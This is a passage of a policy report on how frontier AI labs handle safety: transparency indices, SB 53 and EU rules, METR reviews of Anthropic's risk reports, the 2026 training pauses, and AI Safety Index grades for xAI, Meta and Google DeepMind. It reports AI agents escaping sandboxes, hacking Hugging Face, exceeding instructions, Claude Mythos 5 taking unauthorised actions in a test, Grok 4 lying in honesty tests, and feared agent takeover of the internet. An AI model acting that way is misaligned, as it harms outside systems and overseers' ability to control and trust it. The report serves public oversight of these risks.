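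The team has also changed how it gathers information. In 2023 it used only what was already public. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, and they published new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which explains much of that year's rise. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote their own reports for 2025, while the team compiled those for Anthropic and xAI. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI may be larger than it looks. On the 2025 indicators, Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did, and more.

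Safety tests make up only a small part of the index, so a lab could publish a 200-page card of test results and still score badly because it disclosed little about its training data. Companies tend to disclose their safety tests, according to Wan and colleagues, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company said enough about the overlap between its training data and its tests. This can make a card misleading, because a model trained on the test questions will look more capable than it is, and one trained on safety tests may look better behaved.

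The five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. If so, publicity alone will keep labs from saying nothing, as xAI nearly did, but won't get them to say much more than their rivals.

### What the law now requires

| Law | In force | Duty when a lab releases a model |
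|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Keep technical documentation; under the code of practice, send a model report to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a transparency report no later than the release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due on 1 January 2027 | Broadly the same as California's |

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Large developers' transparency reports must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries, which the public doesn't see, of the risks from models they use internally. New York's lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, but the act gives companies 72 hours to report a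 serious safety incident, while California usually gives 15 days.

A delay like Google's would probably be illegal under SB 53. The Act exempts giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, and Google could have tried to claim that exemption for its "experimental" release. But it would have been hard to argue that evaluation was the main purpose of giving the model to everyone with a Google account. It is less clear whether the Act would have required a report on GPT-4.1, because it applies only above a threshold of training compute and OpenAI has not said how much GPT-4.1 took. A lab that built a leading model with less compute than the threshold would not have to publish a report on it under this law.

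The fine is at most $1 million per violation. Even a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in that much in less than a day, so the law probably works mainly through publicity and the risk of a lawsuit by the state's attorney general.

The European rules go further but require companies to publish less. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A signatory must give the AI Office a detailed report on each of its most capable models by the time the model launches, with a short extension in some cases. The signatory has to publish only a summary, and only if that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

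California's rule that large developers must follow their own frameworks led to a dispute within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. Whichever reading is correct, the dispute gives labs a reason to make their commitments vague.

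### Commitment or compliance

A document is better evidence of commitment if the lab published it before it had to, or included more than it had to. Anthropic published its 120-page system card for Claude 4 four months before California's governor signed SB 53, so it was early by the first measure in California. But European requirements were already coming, and Anthropic knew it would need much of the same material for them that August.

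The risk reports pass the second test more clearly. SB 53 does not require a public report on models that a lab does not release, or anything close to 186 pages. Anthropic also used the August edition to disclose failures. For eleven months, the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors, which totalled 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In another case, AI agents had access to sensitive resources with no monitoring or restrictions. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses each of these admissions in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He was initially sceptical of the reports but came to think they reveal a good deal that Anthropic could have kept quiet.

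Anthropic said in its February risk report that the document was not meant to satisfy every regulation, and that it would address laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. This supports the view that the risk reports are voluntary. It also means that Anthropic can shorten them or stop publishing them without breaking the law.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode sees the separation as a step backwards. In complaints quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he calls the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it contains nothing binding on how Anthropic uses models internally. He also objects to the third version of the policy, which dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Dario Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

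The same third version introduced the risk reports. Anthropic thus replaced a promise about its future conduct with a duty to explain what it had done. A detailed public account might discourage recklessness more than a promise with no outside enforcement, but the lab can still publish a worrying account and carry on. It more or less did so in August, when it raised its own risk rating and, as Axios reports, did not slow development broadly.

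### Whether longer reports say more

METR has read several of these documents with access to material the public lacks. Its verdicts follow a pattern.

| What METR reviewed | Anthropic's rating | METR on the rating | METR on the case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Very low | Agreed | Several supporting claims weak |
| Automated research, February report | Very low | Agreed | Inadequate |
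| Misalignment, August report | Low | Agreed as a best guess | Inadequate for ruling out misalignment |
| Automated research, August report | Low | Agreed | Anthropic may have missed a warning threshold |

The first of these reviews, by METR (2026), drew on unpublished passages and METR's own tests of the model. The second concerned the danger that AI might speed up research faster than people can manage. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field of research. METR expected Anthropic to change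 the report in response.

By August the report was almost twice as long and more carefully argued. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight numbered claims, a list of limitations and a critique by Claude. METR responded in October with Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable of much worse, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

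Knowing why METR agreed with the rating, and not only that it agreed, helps readers judge how the risk could change with a later model. Suppose, as an invented example, that a catastrophe requires a model to have a dangerous goal (a 10 percent chance), be able to act on it unnoticed (1 percent) and get past the safeguards (50 percent). The overall risk is then 0.05 percent. If a later model is capable enough to raise the chance that it can act unnoticed to 50 percent, the risk is 2.5 percent, fifty times higher, though its goals and safeguards are no worse.

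Jurkovic and colleagues could base their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. Some examples that appear only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The 186-page public version therefore gave ordinary readers too favourable a view on at least one important point.

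A long report can also obscure what it discloses. The Next Web points out that most coverage of the August report led with the misalignment rating, as Axios had, while the contractor chats were in the fourth section. Anthropic had disclosed the failure, but few people would have learned of it from the first day's news.

METR got much deeper access that autumn, for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk had been low. But METR thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which Anthropic had not concluded.

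Readers cannot check that judgment themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, which is both a safety reason and a commercial one. METR kept the right to say when a redaction mattered, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

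An outside evaluator can also write the report. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents inside their companies, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, apart from exceptions it listed, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The main weakness of system cards is that each lab chooses what to write about itself, and a report like this avoids it because one evaluator writes about all four labs using the same questions. Companies still have to agree to take part, and xAI was not among the four.

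## What labs did when safety cost them time or market share

A long safety report takes staff time and may embarrass the lab. A lab that holds back a finished model, or stops work on the next one, can lose customers and its lead. Doing so is better evidence of commitment to safety than documents or promises, though a lab can also delay a model for commercial reasons and call it caution. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made sacrifices of this kind, mostly since the spring of 2026. Before then, both had loosened the rules that might have required them to.

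| Act | What the lab gave up | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude, 2022 | The chance to launch a chatbot before ChatGPT | About a year |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Public sales of its strongest model | No end date announced |
| OpenAI pauses some training, summer 2026 | Progress on models meant for release | Two weeks; longer for its largest run |
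| Anthropic pauses some training, summer 2026 | Progress on unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September 2026 | Progress on its most capable models | Until it trusted its new safeguards |

### Models held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. The company wrote that month that it had chosen to use the model for safety research first, and was now releasing it because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In the meantime, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and gained a mass audience. In hindsight, Anthropic lost a huge commercial opportunity by waiting, much larger than the one it knowingly gave up. In mid-2022 nobody knew how many people wanted a chatbot, and Anthropic was a research company with fewer than 100 employees and nothing to sell.

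In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, although it knew how much a leading model was worth. It restricted access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Many of the organisations maintain software that millions of people depend on, and early access gave them a chance to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic offered the selected organisations up to $100 million in free use and set no date for a general release.

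The restriction cost Anthropic sales, but it also had commercial benefits. The announcement advertised how capable the model was, and Anthropic could still charge the chosen customers once their credits ran out. Its own researchers kept using the model, so the restriction didn't necessarily slow work on the next one.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let that work resume piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August,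 its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI also gave a reason unrelated to the attack. On 7 August it had concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Forlini reports that the company had determined Astra posed a Critical risk and that the framework committed it to pausing development at that point. OpenAI wrote only that, on preliminary evidence, Astra "may" meet the threshold. Some Astra training and testing continued under stricter security, which would have been harder to justify if OpenAI had declared the threshold crossed.

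OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts estimated for Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion a year on compute, or about $17 million every three hours. The delay to training probably cost far more than the investigation, but research as a whole did not slow down as much as training did. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. They may have run smaller experiments while the large training runs were delayed, or AI agents may have made experiments quicker to set up.

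Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and covered unreleased models. It followed two incidents of its own, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The company also disclosed that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Security engineers don't count as safety staff under the definition used here, but these engineers had been building products Anthropic could sell. They also slightly outnumbered Anthropic's safety staff, of whom there were at most 140 by Olson's count.

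A lab that pauses loses less when its main rival pauses too. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told her the pauses were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

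OpenAI paused training again on 25 September. Hours earlier it had disclosed that it was reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026). *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later attributed the September pause to an agent that had escaped a training sandbox, and said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI did not say how large the cost was.

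Four days into that pause, OpenAI held its annual developer conference and launched a range of more independent AI products. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay could protect safety work from the pressure public companies face to meet quarterly targets, but it may not have cost OpenAI much, because the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. During Altman's speech, The New York Times published a report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

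OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in early October, but customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so its restraint delayed the Astra models by a few months at most.

### Safety rules that now depend on rivals

| Framework | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023: release a model only if the risk left after safeguards is "medium" or lower | April 2025: OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
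| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind the model's capabilities | February 2026: delay if Anthropic believes it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |

OpenAI said that before lowering a requirement under its new clause, it would confirm that the danger had changed, announce the change to its requirements, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI is not publicly known to have used the clause.

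The reasoning behind the clause is that a safeguard achieves little if attackers can use another company's model. If a rival's unprotected model raised the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1 percent to 3 percent, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would raise it to 3.2 percent, OpenAI would lose business by keeping its safeguards and prevent only a small part of the danger. But the rival might repair or withdraw its model a month later, and OpenAI's less protected model would then keep the chance of an attack high. If every lab adopted such a clause, the least careful one could also lower the standard for all of them. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar exception since October 2024.

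Adler criticised a different change in OpenAI's 2025 framework, one he said the company had left out of its list of revisions. With some exceptions, OpenAI no longer required safety tests on versions of a model given further specialised training. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had run these costly tests only on older models.

Anthropic's revision went further by removing the policy's central promise. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". He could argue that if the most careful lab drops out, it loses its influence and the others set the pace. The third version of the policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

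Chris Painter of METR told Time that the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models, which is a reason for more caution. Nathan Calvin complained that little in the new arrangement is binding. His complaint also applies to the remaining promise to delay, because Anthropic judges for itself whether it leads the race and whether the risk is significant, and outsiders cannot check either judgment.

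In the week of that revision, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The refusal put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. But it concerned what a customer could do with Claude, not how carefully Anthropic develops it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and the events of that week support his view.

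The written rules were also a poor predictor of later behavior. Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other labs did not, it paused some of its training for several weeks.

### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. As the AI Futures Project quotes it, they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Dario Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. They gave up nothing by doing so, because the letter did not commit any lab to slowing down.

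Amodei went further in an essay published on 12 September. He gave two reasons for pacing AI development, by which he did not mean halting training. He argued first that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second reason was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluator access.

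In *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, Oreskovic (2026) reports that Altman told Fortune the industry was not in a position to push capabilities much further without more progress on alignment and monitoring. He considered a 10 percent risk of catastrophe unacceptable. Elon Musk also called for a slowdown. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman then promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to act on safety.

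Competition law is an obstacle to coordination, since rivals that agree to delay their products may look like a cartel. Amodei thinks some forms of coordination will need government support. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met the leading labs on 4 August and produced a voluntary framework for government review of their models, but kept the framework's rules private. In late September, however, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

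On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". Basu reports that the companies agreed to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), and the United States is keeping to self-regulation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

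In November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also regulate the pace of frontier development and set speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages others to race, and that even its own safety standards are "woefully inadequate".

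### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by Altman and Greg Brockman on 30 November, proposes shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future.

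Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces of text that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. The logarithm of perplexity is the "loss" that developers try to reduce in pretraining. Under a limit, labs would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can monitor and understand their models well enough.

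Pachocki had published OpenAI's own scores eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he conceded that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, thanked him and remarked that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve. This was a small example of the "race to the top" that Amodei describes, with OpenAI leading and Anthropic following.

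In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) said he was eager to work with other labs on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but wrote that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system for pacing would need to offset, including that it reflects only pretraining and not the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. A limit based on loss might therefore push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be dangerous because both OpenAI and Anthropic have pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the summer's incidents.

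In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capability rose 52 percent as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models overall. If that held for frontier labs, two years under a fixed perplexity limit would still bring about one ordinary year of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, since labs under a limit would have more reason to look for improvements elsewhere. The estimate itself is also uncertain, with a range of 35 to 75 percent.

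The AI Futures Project has proposed rules that do not rely on perplexity. Besides its minimum share of compute for safety, it suggests barring companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after the model finishes training. This would directly limit the acceleration that worries Amodei, and the public would usually get a model before its developer used it to help build the next one. Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research. In the long term, the group would prefer a limit on each company's level of risk, as estimated by outside assessors, and gives the example of 1 percent existential risk a month. It admits that this is enormously high by aviation standards, but thinks even that limit might be extremely hard to meet.

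### What binds a lab now

| Measure | In effect now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule for severe alerts | Staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Outside enforcement |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Development stops at the Critical threshold until safeguards are ready | A bar on rewriting the rule |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Regular risk reports | A duty to stop if rivals do not |
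| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has begun working with them; OpenAI has promised to | A law that covers every lab |
| White House Accord | Six companies have signed | Penalties |
| Limits based on perplexity | Nothing | A first limit, other labs' agreement, someone to check it, and penalties |

California's law gives published frameworks some legal force, but a company can still change its own. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework again to cover training as well as release. The revision could make the rules stricter or give the company more discretion over what to do when a model reaches the Critical threshold.

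A lab can adopt most of the measures already in effect without falling far behind its rivals. Nearly every measure that would slow a lab for long depends on action by rivals or governments. This fits Amodei's and Altman's view that a lab that slows down alone will lose its lead. It also lets Anthropic and OpenAI call for a slowdown while continuing to release better models.

### Which explanations fit the timing

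Competition best explains the two retreats. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1 and a day before OpenAI launched o3. The revision added a clause that is explicitly about rivals' actions. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for its change too. California's law, which came into force eight weeks before Anthropic's revision, is a weaker explanation. It might have given the company a reason to avoid strict promises, but Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework.

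In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and began moving engineers to security. The best explanation is that the danger had grown. Anthropic was not reacting to the July incidents, which came three months later, and no law is known to have required either step. Commercial motives may have contributed, since banks and software companies want a supplier that can keep its own systems secure.

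The summer pauses are harder to explain, because the attack on Hugging Face was both new evidence of danger and a public scandal. According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The Astra finding supports this, since outsiders could not have known about it unless OpenAI told them. But reports disagree about when OpenAI first halted work, with Condon saying July and Nolan saying August. If it was July, the Astra finding of 7 August cannot have caused the halt, though it may have kept the largest run on hold.

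OpenAI's earlier behaviour suggests that it paused training because of the incident and the pressure that followed. Some of its staff had seen agents using the improvised message board in late May, and executives had reportedly dismissed other warnings, yet the company is not known to have paused any training until its agents attacked another company. It may have been protecting its reputation, but it may also have been responding to the danger, since a successful attack is much stronger evidence of danger than a warning. If OpenAI paused over a danger that only it knew about, while its rivals kept training, that would be better evidence that it was acting on more than concern for its reputation.

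Amodei and Altman made their September statements within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Public alarm may have affected what they said and when, but Anthropic was already planning to say something. About a week before Coxon resigned, it had announced that it would soon explain how it meant to contribute to pacing. The threat of federal law was probably not decisive for OpenAI's second pause, since Trump had indicated that week that he planned no crackdown, though state lawmakers and courts could still act.

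## How Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta compare with OpenAI and Anthropic

All five frontier labs have published safety frameworks, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened their commitments to pause if a model looked too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In practice, the labs have diverged. Meta tests more than it used to, xAI's small safety team has lost its leaders, and Google DeepMind has stayed fairly close to OpenAI on the few measures that cover both.

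### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The index has graded all five labs four times since December 2024. Its 2026 survey of companies had 35 questions on whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety teams. The outside reviewers, mostly professors and AI governance specialists, grade the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI more capable than people), governance and information sharing. Reviewers grade the areas they know, and each decides how much each indicator counts. The institute averages their grades in each area, counting an A as 4 points and a D as 1, and then averages the six areas.

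| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
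| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

Reviewers judge each company against fixed standards, so adding companies shouldn't change a lab's own grade, but changing the indicators can. Every lab in the table scored higher in July 2025 than in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), but the institute had cut the number of indicators by about a fifth by then. OpenAI's score rose the most, although nearly half of its AGI safety staff had left during 2024. The Future of Life Institute's July edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), advised the company to rebuild its "lost safety team capacity".

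The last two editions are easier to compare because the 2026 edition kept all 35 earlier indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use, and six of its seven reviewers had served on the previous panel. Small changes in score still mean little. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C was a loss of 0.03 points. If three reviewers grade each area, one reviewer who changes a single grade by a full letter can move a company's overall score by 0.06. It would take four such changes to produce Meta's gain of 0.22 and nine to produce xAI's loss of 0.52.

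The survey probably accounts for part of both changes. Meta answered it in 2026 but not in 2025, and xAI did the reverse. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, where Meta rose from D- to D+ and xAI fell from C to D. Those information-sharing grades would explain roughly half of Meta's gain and a third of xAI's loss. The rest came from other areas, such as governance, where xAI fell from D to F.

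The survey also asks how many technical staff work on safety, the question that bears most directly on resourcing. xAI was the only one of the five labs to give a number in the three latest editions. It reported four such staff in July 2025.

### xAI

Three of the four were "AI safety engineers", who did long-range research and worked on current models, and the fourth worked on product safety. Mentat's figure for March 2026 was two or three. A team of that size is too small, whatever its share of the company, because someone has to test each model for biological, chemical and hacking risks, look for signs of misalignment, build filters and write up the results. Most of this work is no smaller at a young company.

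xAI was also slow to produce its documents. It had promised a safety framework at the Seoul summit in May 2024, published a draft in February 2025 and said it would finish within three months, but the final version came out on 20 August. In the meantime it released Grok 4, on 9 July, without a safety report. Users soon found odd faults. When someone asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When someone asked for its opinion, it looked up what Elon Musk had said. xAI explained both faults and changed the model's instructions, Fortune (2025) reported. A tester could have found either in an afternoon, so they suggest that xAI skipped cheap checks as well as expensive ones.

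xAI published the Grok 4 model card on the same day as its final framework, six weeks after releasing the model. That delay was longer than Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro but half as long as OpenAI's with GPT-4o. The card covered dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking, along with honesty and refusal of harmful requests. xAI's framework set numerical limits, which the index's reviewers want from every lab, but one limit allowed a model to lie in just under half the cases in a test of honesty under pressure. Grok 4 lied in 43 percent of cases and still met that limit, which was easy to check but too lenient to be much of a restraint.

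Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025 after he repeatedly complained that it was neglecting safety. He was about to give xAI's leaders a presentation on the subject, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

In early 2026, people used Grok to undress real people in photographs, including minors. The scandal had more to do with product decisions than with the number of safety staff. In the spring of 2025, xAI had asked workers who helped shape Grok's answers to sign a waiver agreeing to handle sexual material, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. A larger safety team would have helped only if it could overrule such decisions.

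SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Norman Mu, who had led the safety team, and Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, left around that time. Fortune (2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder responsible for research and safety, resigned just after the merger. By mid-March ten of xAI's twelve founders had left, the company was cutting staff, and Musk said it was being "rebuilt from the foundations up" (The Next Web, *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*).

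A former xAI employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, The Decoder reports. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes a description of safety as a "dead org". Many outlets repeated these remarks, but they all come from a few anonymous people in one article, who may have left on bad terms. Musk answered that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). His reply resembles Dean Ball's case for building safety into all development, but Ball also wanted some central oversight. The index's reviewers found no such oversight at xAI. They found no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions, and saw "no evidence of a meaningful safety team".

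xAI did not answer the survey, which could partly explain that verdict. But its own answer a year earlier was four people, and several of those in charge have since left. The merger seems to have sped up a decline from an already very low level. It also made xAI part of a much larger company that could afford to hire, so lack of money is no longer a possible excuse.

### Meta

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. The team had mainly worked on problems such as biased training data. Few of its members would count as safety staff under the definition used here, so the breakup is poor evidence that Meta cut alignment research or dangerous-capability testing. Meta was doing little of either at the time, and as late as July 2025 the index's reviewers found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind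 reported substantive tests for capabilities that could help someone carry out a biological attack or a large cyberattack.

Meta arguably needed such tests more than its rivals, because it let anyone download its Llama models. A company can add a filter after release to a model on its own servers, but it can't change copies that people have downloaded. The index advised Meta to spend much more on technical safety research, especially on safeguards that users can't remove from a downloaded model.

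Under its first safety framework, published in February 2025, Meta starts from a catastrophic outcome and assesses whether a model would make it possible. The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Meta with the only thresholds based on outcomes, but objected that a model would have to be very dangerous before Meta had to act. Meta also had not shown more than minimal investment in safety research, according to Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025).

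Meta created a superintelligence lab in 2025, and by mid-2026 it had named a team there for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment in its survey answer, as well as an AI security team. It gave no headcounts, but pointed the institute to a safety and preparedness report on its Muse Spark model. Reviewers credited Meta with doing more internal and outside testing, and with paying outsiders to find faults that could lead to catastrophe. They still thought its analysis of chemical and biological threats was inadequate, and noted that its framework gave the board no power over releases.

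Meta's grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C-, and its overall score rose even though its grade for current harms fell. These changes are fairly good evidence of improvement, and they don't fit the theory that every lab becomes more careless as its models become more valuable. California's transparency law, which came into force between the two editions, could have caused the improvement.

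### Google DeepMind

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about $350 billion in revenue in 2024, most of it from advertising. Google DeepMind can therefore buy chips without first selling a model or persuading investors, while OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on both sales and investment. This should make a delay easier for Google to survive, but it doesn't necessarily make Google more willing to delay.

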